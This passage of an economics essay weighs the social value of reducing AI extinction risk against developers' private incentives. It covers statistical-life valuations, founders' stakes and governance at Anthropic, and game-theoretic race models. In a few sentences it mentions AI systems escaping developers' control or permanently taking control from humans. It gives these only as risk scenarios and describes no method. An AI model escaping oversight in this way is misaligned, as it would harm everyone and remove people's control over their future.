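If Alice wants Bob to have his lounge and doesn't mind what he pays for it, the benefits really are $300 and they should take the flat. *Altruism and the value of other people's safety* (Jones-Lee, 1991) proves that willingness to pay for others' safety counts in full only when people are indifferent to everything else that affects others' wellbeing. In a population of 340 million, even very weak concern of this kind would matter. If each person valued a stranger's safety at one hundred-millionth of what the stranger would pay for it, the total value would be 4.4 times what people would pay for their own safety. But if people care more about others' wealth than about their safety, the usual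 VSL is too high, as Long points out in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*.

The best-known measurement, which Bergstrom describes, comes from a survey that Viscusi and two colleagues ran in Greensboro, North Carolina. People offered about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for everyone in the country. The country has more than thirty times as many people as the state, so the answers look more like donations to a good cause than a price for each life. The question also let people ignore what others would have to pay. Bergstrom mentions a remedy proposed by the economist Per-Olov Johansson, in which respondents are told that every other person will pay exactly what the project is worth to that person. Others then gain nothing on balance, so only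 concern for their safety in particular could raise a respondent's answer.

Brady (2008), in *The Value of Human Life*, argues for raising the VSL on the assumption that people care mainly about others' safety. The assumption is plausible for parents, who may worry far more about a child's life than about the child's future tax bills. It is less clear that people care about strangers in this way. Without better evidence, the plain sum is a reasonable starting point and the Greensboro multiple is an upper limit.

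### Personal devices and public programmes

If people are at all altruistic, they should pay at least as much for a programme that protects everyone as for a device that gives only them the same protection. *Private and public willingness to pay for safety* (Andersson, Levivier and Lindberg) proposes this as a test of whether survey answers make sense.

People often say they would pay more for a private safety measure than for a public one that reduces their risk equally. In the 1990s, economists asked one group of people what they would pay for a safety device for their cars, and another group what they would pay for better roads that would reduce the risk by the same amount. The first group would pay more. Svensson and Vredin (2007), in *Willingness to Pay for Private and Public Safety*, write that earlier research had almost always found this pattern. In their own survey, people's age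 and attitudes accounted for part of the difference.

Altruism might partly explain why people offer less for a public road safety programme than for a private safety device. The programme taxes everyone, unlike a device, which only its buyer pays for. Someone who cares about other people's money, and who thinks the programme costs most of them more than it is worth, should offer less for it. People may also doubt that the government will deliver the promised safety, or they may like some products more than others. In *Willingness to pay for private and public traffic safety improvements*, Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2025) studied the risks to cyclists and other vulnerable road users. They found that the amount people say they would pay depends on the good as well as on who provides it.

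No personal device protects against extinction, so a survey about AI safety would have to ask about a public programme. It would probably produce a lower VSL than wage data do. Whether to use the lower figure depends on why it is lower. If people offer to pay less because they doubt that the programme would work, their offers reflect how much they think it would reduce δ. A government that already allows for the programme's possible failure in its estimate of δ should not also use a lower VSL.

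### Many deaths at once, and many dangers at once

The plain sum treats a one-in-a-million chance of killing 340 million people as equivalent to 340 separate accidents that each kill one person. Many people feel the first is worse. Others can bring up the accident victims' children and carry on their work, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. But each death is equally bad for the person who dies in either case, and the accidents also leave bereaved families, while extinction would leave nobody to grieve.

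Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which only 23% of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today. This suggests that people who give extinction special weight are thinking mostly about the lost future, and much less about the number of deaths at one time.

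The manner of death may also matter. The EPA and the British Treasury have recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents because cancer is a more unpleasant way to die. Shulman and Thornley think the same reasoning applies to nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. It would apply less to an AI system that killed everyone quickly.

Money spent on preventing one catastrophe can't be spent on preventing another. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that even when preventing each of several catastrophes would be worth its cost, preventing all of them may not be. Suppose a country faces ten dangers, and removing each one is worth 15% of its income and costs 10%. Each project is worthwhile by itself, but all ten would use up the country's whole income. As the country pays for more projects, each remaining dollar becomes more valuable, so the later projects stop being worthwhile.

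One safety measure can also reduce how much risk another removes. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects many people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, which makes the total risk 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of the first event, and early detection would halve the chance of the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

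Competition for funding from other dangers hardly matters for AI safety at its present scale. A programme that cost $400 billion over ten years would take about 0.14% of American GDP a year. Competition would matter much more if a government planned to spend several percent of GDP on AI and similar amounts on pandemics and nuclear war.

### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent all future people from being born. How much this adds to the loss depends almost entirely on the discount rate. Suppose 3.4 million Americans are born each year, or 1% of the present population. At $10 million each, a year's births are worth $34 trillion. Discounted at 3% a year, all future births are worth about $1,100 trillion, which raises the total loss by a third. With no discounting, each century of births adds as much as the whole present population, and a million years of births would multiply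 the total by about 10,000.

Longtermists, who think that improving the distant future should be a major priority, often accept something like the larger number. Shulman and Thornley object that if the loss of future generations is that bad, almost any sacrifice today is worthwhile for a tiny cut in existential risk. A government that took this seriously might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on risky technologies, build self-sustaining colonies cut off from the rest of the world, and reduce Social Security to pay for it all, and voters would remove it from office. So a democracy can't base its spending on the assumption that future people count fully, though this doesn't show that they count for nothing.

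They suggest counting what living people would pay for the sake of future ones. If each American gave $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges in which a few people might survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Bergstrom's objection to counting altruism does not apply here. If Alice cares about Bob, she has to count the rent he pays as well as the lounge he enjoys, but people who are not yet born will pay nothing for today's refuges.

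### The case for more spending without the distant future

Shulman and Thornley's main claim is that the American government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together, these risks come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

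They then consider a package of measures that includes vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If all the benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, the highest rate then in use, it is worth $646 billion today, which is still more than the package costs. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

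These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley themselves estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The weak part of the argument is the assumption that the package reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. The package breaks even at 0.06 points, so they have some room for error, but the answer still depends on Ord's estimates. If the true risk is a tenth of what he thinks and the package removes the same fraction of it, the cautious estimate of the benefit falls to $65 billion, which is less than the package costs. On Shulman and Thornley's preferred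 assumptions, the benefit would still be twice the cost. Surveys of AI researchers give some support for a high risk, but Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complaining that one large survey asked many of its questions from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

Valuing years of life instead of lives makes it less clear that the package is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley calculate that preventing a catastrophe would save Americans about 14.6 billion years of life. At $100,000 a year, the cautious estimate of the benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health analysts often cite, the benefit is $206 billion and the package fails the cost-benefit test, although they believe many of its measures would pass separately.

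AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the package's cost, so it can be justified by a much smaller reduction in risk than the rest of the package would need. On the cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in 65,000. Anthropic's shareholders would gain at most $20 million from that reduction, so a developer could lose heavily on a project that is well worth the government's money.

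### What asteroid defence implies

At a conference on the economics of advanced AI, the economist Judith Chevalier used American spending on asteroid defence to estimate that society is willing to pay about $750,000 to save a life, according to Joshua Gans, who attended. This method divides what a government spends on reducing a danger by the number of deaths it expects the spending to prevent. For example, a programme that cost $150 million a year and prevented an average of 200 deaths a year would imply a value of $750,000 per life.

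At that price, American lives are worth $255 trillion, a thirteenth of the usual sum. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of their package's benefit falls to about $69 billion, far below its cost. On their preferred assumptions, the benefit is about $510 billion, which still exceeds the cost. The gap between the value to a developer and the value to society also remains very large, since $255 trillion is 200 times what Anthropic was worth at its first-day closing price.

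Chevalier's approach has some merit because asteroid budgets come from real decisions about a shared and very unlikely disaster, and voters have had decades to ask for more spending. Wages, by contrast, show the extra pay people want for taking a one-in-10,000 risk themselves.

But a low cost per life may only mean that safety was cheap. A family that buys a $20 smoke alarm with a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a life spends $20,000 per life, and it would probably have paid much more. Spending per life is therefore only the minimum that society would pay, unless society also turned down a further measure that cost more per life. The figure also depends on whose lives are counted. Americans pay for a defence that protects the whole world, so if the $750,000 is an average over deaths worldwide, the cost per American life is about $18 million, which is more than the VSL.

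The approach also infers the value of life from the government's budget, which assumes that the government chose that budget well. Shulman and Thornley argue that it didn't, because people find it hard to picture a global catastrophe and politicians gain little from preventing one. By the same reasoning, the EPA's treatment of fine particles would show that American lives are worth nothing. Spending on other dangers implies quite different values. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit Covid, and Lashkari puts its current spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. People seem to pay more when they can see the deaths, which they can't with a future asteroid impact.

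### Applying the figure to extinction

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises several doubts about using the VSL for AI risk at all. One is that it settles less than it seems to. Let ε be the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The condition for the best spending per person then becomes

x = ε × δ × VSL.

With a 1% risk and a VSL of $10 million, the best spending per person, x, is ε times $100,000. If ε is 0.01, that is $1,000. Jones's baseline is nearly $14,000 because he assumes that safety spending is much more effective. People who use the same VSL can therefore arrive at budgets that differ by a factor of nearly 14 because they disagree about how well the spending works.

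He also asks whether human extinction is the same thing as the death of every individual. Adding up the value of individual lives treats the two as the same, which leaves out any value people place on art, science or family lines continuing after their own death. Existential catastrophes that kill nobody are even harder to value. Lashkari mentions extreme concentration of political power, and a permanent loss of human control to AI systems would be another example. The VSL measures what people would pay to avoid death, so it can't be used to estimate what they would pay to avoid living without power over their own future.

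The calculations so far use a single number for δ, but nobody knows its true value. Many people are ambiguity averse, meaning that they dislike not knowing the odds in addition to disliking the risk itself. An extremely cautious planner would choose the policy that does best in the worst case across all plausible values of δ. If estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, such a planner acts as if the risk were 10%, and values a measure that removes a fixed share of the risk ten times as highly as at 1%. A country that treated every danger this way would soon run out of money, the problem Martin and Pindyck describe.

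Finally, a single calculation leaves out learning. Lashkari cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society learns how dangerous a technology is while adopting it. That can be a reason to adopt it slowly at first. It can also make a safety test worth more than the risk it removes directly, because the result informs the next decision.

The table compares each adjustment with the plain sum of $3,400 trillion.

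| Reason the social value may differ | Direction | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Using the current VSL of $14.2 million | Up | 1.4 times |
| Valuing years of life at $100,000 each | Down | 0.4 times |
| Counting the whole world | Up | 4 times if values follow income, 24 times if all lives count equally |
| Concern for others' overall welfare | None | No change |
| Concern for others' safety alone | Up | At most 5 or 6 times, from the Greensboro survey |
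| Lower offers for public programmes in surveys | Down | Unsettled, and partly doubt about whether the programmes work |
| Aversion to many deaths at once | Up, for those who share it | Unknown |
| Other catastrophes competing for money | Down | Negligible at 0.14% of GDP, large at tens of percent |
| Future generations | Up | 1.3 times with 3% discounting, thousands of times with none |
| Ambiguity aversion | Up | Up to 10 times if estimates of the risk run from 0.1% to 10% |
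| Asteroid spending as the measure of value | Down | 0.075 times |

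## Whether owners' fear for their own lives closes the gap

Human extinction would kill an AI developer's owners as well as making their shares worthless. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks this brings their interests close to everyone else's. He argued this in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, in reply to a report that compared AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers. The owner of a chemical plant can live upstream of its pollution, but an AI developer's owners couldn't escape human extinction.

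The people building AI will make huge profits if it goes well, and they will die too if it kills everyone. Barnett concludes that private incentives already include much of what society should care about, and he doubts that the best pace of AI development for society is much slower than the actual pace. People would want AI for longer lives and greater wealth even if no developer had a rival. He thinks those who press ahead mostly believe extinction is less likely than their critics do, or care more about the benefits, and he sees this as an ordinary disagreement about facts and values.

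Barnett worries more about ignorance than about bad incentives. Nobody can reliably predict what AI will do to the world over several decades, so a developer with good incentives could still make a terrible mistake. A tax on AI development might correct for harms that developers ignore, but reducing ignorance requires research into AI's likely effects.

The report he was answering accused AI companies of both racing and spending too little on safety. His argument is much stronger against the charge of racing.

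### Why a selfish person can choose as society would

The working paper behind Jones's 2024 article on accepting risk, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, contains a mathematical version of Barnett's point. Suppose N identical people run an AI for T years. Each person's consumption grows at a rate g, from c0 to c0e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is now the risk per year. Their total expected wellbeing is proportional to

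N × e^(−δT) × u(c0e^(gT)).

N multiplies the whole expression, so it has no effect on the best T. A selfish person choosing only for herself would run the AI for exactly as long as a government choosing for everyone, because her share of the gain equals her share of the danger. She stops when

u(c)/(c·u'(c)) = g/δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six for the average American, who consumes $40,000 a year and values a year of life at roughly $250,000. If the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, this person will start it only if the extinction risk is below about 1.7% a year.

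How long she keeps it running depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to her, which economists describe with a number, γ. At γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. At γ = 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. If the yearly risk is 1% and she has log utility, she runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. At γ = 2, she stops after four and a half years, when she is 57% richer and has accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, she doesn't start the AI at γ = 1 or γ = 2.

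These results give some support to Barnett's view of the pace of AI, as does an extension of Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, the summary for non-economists. The extension considers a six-month pause that would lower the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. With 30% growth from AI, the pause makes society worse off in most cases because it delays the benefits. It helps only if the value of extra money falls slowly as people get richer and either people discount the future very little or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. However, the extension also allows for 2% growth without AI, which makes running a dangerous AI less attractive.

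### Longer lives and founders who are already rich

Jones also considers a single, permanent choice about whether to adopt an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but immediately exposes society to a one-time risk of extinction. The calculation is the same for a selfish person who discounts her own future by 1% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of dying from other causes. Jones then supposes that the AI also halves this death rate.

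The table shows the largest extinction risk that such a person would accept. The columns for the average American are Jones's results. For the founder, we put consumption of $4 million a year, 100 times the average, into his formula.

| Value of γ | Average American, faster growth only | Average American, faster growth and half the death rate | Rich founder, faster growth only | Rich founder, faster growth and half the death rate |
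|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 24% | 48% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.05% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 0.0002% | 25% |

If γ is 2 or more, a rich founder who wants only money should be far more cautious than the public. At γ = 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 0.07%. Anthropic's co-founders are much richer than the founder in the table. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth $23 billion at the first-day closing price. Financial Express reports that each was selling 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth about $280 million at the offer price.

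Longer life changes the answer because it keeps its value as people get richer. Cutting the founder's yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5% raises his or her discounted life expectancy from 50 years to 67. A 25% risk of extinction cancels that gain. An equally rich but older investor, with a 5% yearly chance of dying, would accept an extinction risk of about 42% to halve that chance. In his message on the day Anthropic went public, Amodei described losing his father to a disease that later became curable, according to Hindustan Times.

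Most people would share in longer lives, so this motive doesn't by itself set founders against the public. When Jones gives more weight to people not yet born and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. In another of his examples, with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. A government that cared about future generations might therefore be either more or less cautious than a selfish founder.

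### Status, power and distrust

Founders take too much risk when their gains are unusually large relative to the danger they face, and for rich people those gains are unlikely to be money. Suppose a successful AI would improve everyone's life by 3%, and a founder would value being the person who built it as much as a further 5% improvement in her own life. Most people would accept an extinction risk of up to about 3%, but she would accept up to about 7%. Power over the technology could also raise the risk she would accept.

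Barnett regards Elon Musk as a vivid but unusual example of someone who fears what his rivals would do with AI. He thinks Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are more like ordinary chief executives, who want profits and market share. But if they are already rich and γ is 2 or more, no amount of profit would make them accept even a 1% chance of death. They must therefore either think the risk is much smaller than that or want something besides money.

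Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more, and both are still building AI. Hope that AI will lengthen their lives could explain this, as could distrust of rivals. A founder who expects a less careful company to build the same system gains little safety by refusing to build it. Carl Shulman made a similar argument in his reply to Barnett.

### Adding the owners' lives to the private stake

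N drops out of Jones's model because everyone shares both the growth and the danger, but the developer alone pays for a safeguard.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi. At $10 million each, their lives add $53 billion to the private stake, V. If we assume that each of the seven co-founders values their own life at $100 billion, they add another $700 billion. With the shares at their first-day closing value of $1.27 trillion, V comes to about $2 trillion. The value of American lives alone is about $3,400 trillion, so counting the lives of employees and co-founders raises the private stake from 0.04% of that total to 0.06%.

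Assuming that each founder values their own life at $100 billion is generous. At γ = 2, someone who spends $4 million a year would value each year of life at about $2.8 billion, and 40 years at $112 billion. But if the value of a statistical life rises only in proportion to income, as the Department of Transportation assumes, the same person's life would be valued at $1 billion. For the founders' combined valuation to match the social total, each would have to value their own life at nearly $500 trillion, about as much as all the private wealth in the world.

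Even the $53 billion for the staff may be too high, because the company has little financial reason to count it. Unlike a miner who moves to a safer job, an engineer who leaves Anthropic faces almost the same chance of extinction as one who stays, so she has no selfish reason to demand higher pay for the risk. She might still object on principle, or refuse to work on a model she thought was dangerous.

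Owners' fear for their own lives adds even less incentive in a catastrophe that most people survive. Covid killed about 0.4% of Americans. If Anthropic's founders and staff were as exposed as everyone else, a pandemic with the same death rate would add about $3 billion to the company's private stake, compared with a nationwide loss of $13 trillion from deaths. Founders could also afford to isolate themselves.

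### When founders spend other people's money

Adding everything into one private stake treats the owners as a single person who pays for all the safety spending. The founders own only about 10% of Anthropic, so other shareholders pay about $90 of every $100 it spends on safety, while the founders still get the full benefit to their own lives.

Let s be the founders' share of the company and L the value they place on their own lives. If the company spends x to cut the extinction risk by Δ, they pay sx and gain Δ(sV + L), where V now means only the company's market value. They support the spending if

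x < Δ(V + L/s).

The less of a company an owner holds, the more of its money that owner should be willing to spend on staying alive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with a combined stake of about 2%. Their special voting share would let each of them keep a say in controlling the company even after giving away 98%, which would leave them with a combined 0.2%.

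The table values the founders' lives at $700 billion in total. As in the pandemic example, the last column assumes a 1% risk, half of it avoidable, and a cost of $1 billion to halve the avoidable part.

| Who decides, and what they count | Most they would spend to cut extinction risk by one in a million | Total shortfall in safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, counting only their shares | $1.3 million | $11.4 billion |
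| Shareholders, also counting founders' and staff's lives | $2 million | $10.7 billion |
| Founders who own 10% | $8.3 million | $8.7 billion |
| Founders who own 2% | $36 million | $6.5 billion |
| Founders who own 0.2% | $351 million | $3.3 billion |
| Society, counting American lives | $3.4 billion | None |

Founders' fear for their own lives therefore does much more to close the gap when they control the company but own little of it. This case supports Barnett's argument on safety spending best, but it depends heavily on the assumption that each founder values their own life at $100 billion. If they value it at $1 billion, founders who own 0.2% would spend at most $4.8 million to cut the risk of catastrophe by one in a million.

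The table also assumes that founders don't care about the shares they have given away. They may want the charities that receive the shares to have as much money as possible, in which case they still care about the cost of safety spending. They may also fear losing the company's lead more than losing its cash, and giving away shares doesn't reduce their loss if the company falls behind.

Small shareholders have little say, but they have an even stronger selfish reason to favour safety. For someone with the usual value of a statistical life (VSL), a one-in-a-million cut in her risk of death is worth $10. If she owns $1,000 of Anthropic shares, the company could spend $12.7 billion on that cut before her share of the cost reached $10.

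### Who decides

Anthropic's seven founders each have one vote on how to use their special 50.1% voting share, and a majority must agree, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A single frightened founder therefore can't direct it without persuading others. Without a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, according to Lichtenberg. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains, which makes a quick takeover harder.

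Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who choose most of the board, as "financially disinterested", so safety spending shouldn't cost them anything personally. They include the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can't dismiss CEO Dario Amodei directly but can replace most of the directors who supervise him. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

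Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. This duty lets them count some of H, the external loss, but doesn't specify how much weight to give it. Directors who gave other people's lives a hundredth of the weight they gave the company's money would count $34 trillion of the loss, about 27 times the value of the shares. Even a little concern for others could therefore raise safety spending more than the founders' fear for their own lives would.

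Control is more concentrated at Meta, which develops the Muse models. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so the company's safety spending depends on one person's fears and beliefs about AI. His control has already let Meta resist its shareholders over children's safety. According to The Straits Times, Meta opposed activists who raised the subject at annual meetings for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about it. The harm to children didn't threaten Zuckerberg's own life, so the case is weak evidence of how he would respond to a risk of extinction.

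### What the owners believe

An owner who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible will spend nothing to reduce it, however much she values her life. With half the risk avoidable and a halving cost of $1 billion, Anthropic's shareholders would spend nothing if they considered only the value of their shares and thought the risk was below 0.23%. Founders who own 10% and value their lives at $100 billion each would spend nothing if they thought the risk was below about 0.034%.

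But disagreement about the risk can't explain the whole gap in spending, contrary to what Barnett's argument would suggest. If everyone agreed that the risk was 1 in 10,000, those shareholders and founders would still spend nothing, while society would want $6.9 billion spent.

The people who run AI companies are also probably more optimistic than equally well-informed outsiders. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone has a good reason to leave an AI company, as an Anthropic researcher did in September 2026, or not to start one. Those who stay may find it easier to believe the danger is small because their wealth and careers depend on going ahead. Amodei's own estimate shows that there are exceptions.

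Developers also have too little incentive to correct their mistakes, so the ignorance that worries Barnett is partly an incentive problem. Suppose a $100 million experiment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise cause extinction. The experiment is worth $34 billion to society but only about $20 million to Anthropic's shareholders, founders and staff, including the value they place on their own lives, so a company that considered only the private benefit would not run it.

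## How rivalry between developers changes the incentive

Carl Shulman replied to Barnett that the fear of dying with everyone else restrains a developer less when it has rivals. Such a developer counts only the risk it adds beyond what its competitors would have taken anyway. Being slightly ahead also brings a large reward, and can make the difference between huge profits and bankruptcy for a company.

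Shulman thinks that most company leaders who expect to build very powerful AI would like a year or two for safety testing as they get close, but that competition prevents them from taking that time. He doesn't claim that they want to stop, and he opposes a permanent ban even though he puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 10% or more. Barnett agrees that competition speeds up AI, but not by enough to change his mind about the pace.

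### When a rival would take the risk anyway

How far Shulman's argument holds depends on how the developers' risks combine. Suppose four developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the total risk 7.76%. If one of them halves its own risk, the total falls to 6.82%. This removes 0.94 percentage points, compared with a full point if the developer had no rivals, so it keeps 94% of the benefit. In the earlier example where $1 billion halves the avoidable risk, losing the other 6% would lower the owners' safety spending by about $90 million, from $1.9 billion. Rivals greatly weaken the incentive only if they are very dangerous. If the other three each had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the careful developer would keep about half of the benefit.

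A developer's incentive to reduce risk changes if a rival can take its place. Suppose two companies are competing to build a very powerful system, and only the first to build it can cause the catastrophe. One company has a 2% risk of causing it and considers being more careful.

| What the careful developer does | Its chance of being first | Total risk if the rival's risk is 2% | Total risk if the rival's risk is 4% |
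|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 2% | 3% |
| Halves its risk without losing time | 50% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Halves its risk but falls behind | 10% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Stops | 0% | 2% | 4% |

A developer that stops building AI does not reduce the risk of catastrophe if its rival is equally risky. Caution increases the risk if it lets a more dangerous rival take the lead.

Even when safety work doesn't slow a developer down, the developer gets less from it in this case, because the work matters only if that developer wins. Each of four evenly matched developers has a one-in-four chance of winning. At those odds, the owners who would have spent $1.9 billion in the earlier example would spend nothing.

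Real catastrophes probably fall between these cases. An accident in which a system escapes its developer's control is closer to the independent case. Misuse is closer to the replacement case, because if one model refuses to help someone make a virus, that person can try another.

A developer is also much more likely to lose its lead by delaying than by spending money on safety. In mid-2026 Anthropic still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to thezvi, so it could have spent several billion on safety without slowing down. Suppose its shares would be worthless if a rival won. Owners who cared only about their shares would reject a delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point if it also lowered their chance of winning from 50% to 49%. Their shares would be worthless after either a rival's win or extinction, but for everyone else extinction would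 be far worse.

### Why a shared loss can cancel out

The finance scholar David Tan takes the replacement case to its limit in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. As before, deploying costs I and is safe with probability π, and otherwise both firms lose D. If the system is safe, the firm that deploys first, the leader, gets a prize P except for a share S, which goes to the follower. The leader can therefore expect

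(1 − S)πP − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower can expect

SπP − (1 − π)D.

A firm that is sure its rival will deploy compares these two amounts. The expected loss, (1 − π)D, appears in both of them and cancels out, so the firm prefers to lead if

P > I/(π(1 − 2S)).

A planner who adds up the two firms' payoffs would deploy only if

P > (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

With I at 1, π at 0.9, S at 0 and D at 100, a firm will deploy for any prize above 1.1, while the planner would require a prize above 23.3. If the prize is 5, the leader expects to lose 6.5 and the follower 10, so each firm would rather lead. Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the planner's threshold to 223 but leaves the firm's at 1.1.

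Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious accident that most people survive, would slow the race only if it made governments change the payoffs, because frightening the firms would not be enough. Both firms would gain a lot by waiting if they could agree to do so. In the model, doubling the time spent on safety research would cut a 10% risk to 1%, and the planner's threshold would drop from 23.3 to 3.0.

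Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if each firm believes it is the safer one. Suppose a firm puts its own chance of deploying safely at 90% and its rival's at 89%. Going first then reduces its expected loss by 1, which covers the investment, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this the saviour premium and finds the same reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. A developer that really is safer has a good reason to go first, but two rivals can't both be the safer one. In this model, the firm that fears catastrophe most is the most eager to race.

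### Changing the payoffs

Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the firm that deploys pay an extra amount, L, if its system causes a catastrophe. The follower doesn't owe L, so it doesn't cancel out, and the firm's threshold becomes

P > (I + (1 − π)L)/(π(1 − 2S)).

If the winner takes everything, this matches the planner's threshold when L is 2D, or 200 in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, or collect it after an extinction. He therefore proposes that developers deposit money before they deploy and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows.

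That design needs a much smaller deposit than his formula suggests, because under the formula, the firm loses its deposit only in the one deployment in ten that goes wrong. A firm certain to forfeit its deposit would need to put up only 20 for the same effect. The scheme would then depend on the quality of the certificate, because a certified firm would risk no deposit.

The other remedy is to give the follower part of the prize. To match the planner's threshold, the follower's share has to be

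S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is 48% in the example. A share of 40% raises the firm's threshold only from 1.1 to 5.6. At 50%, neither firm would ever want to go first, because the leader would pay for the investment and get no more of the prize than the follower. The two firms might then hold back an AI that was safe and very useful, although Tan thinks that erring in this direction is reasonable when the alternative is ruin.

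Tan suggests a windfall clause, an advance promise to share extreme profits from AI. If the money went to the public instead of the rival, the firm would have to give away 95% of the prize to reach the planner's threshold, because the rival would still get nothing.

Tan also considers letting rivals monitor each other's progress. A firm has no need to hurry if it can see that its rival is years behind, but it may rush out an unsafe system if it sees that the rival is about to deploy. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

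### When restraint is stable

A firm in Tan's model never considers what would happen if neither firm deployed. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, allow for joint restraint. Their players are two countries, each of which can develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The country that finishes first gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still finishes first with probability x, which is less than a half. Both countries bear a cost c if either of them accelerates, and neither bears it if both keep to the normal pace. Restraint is then stable if

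(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, a country that expects the other to hold back has no reason to accelerate, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that slowed down alone would bear the cost anyway and would probably lose the race.

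A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier in Abraham and colleagues' model but has no effect on the decision in Tan's. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will deploy regardless, so waiting can't prevent the catastrophe. In the first model, waiting prevents it if the rival also waits.

A small extension of Tan's model covers the cases in between. Let r be the probability that the rival deploys if the firm waits. If the winner takes everything, the firm deploys when

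P > (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D)/π.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Smallest prize for which the firm deploys |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.2 |
| 50% | 6.7 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 100% | 1.1 |

The firm's fear of ruin counts only to the extent that it expects its rival to wait. Shulman's argument applies in full when r is 100%, and weakens as developers come to trust one another or can check what the others are doing.

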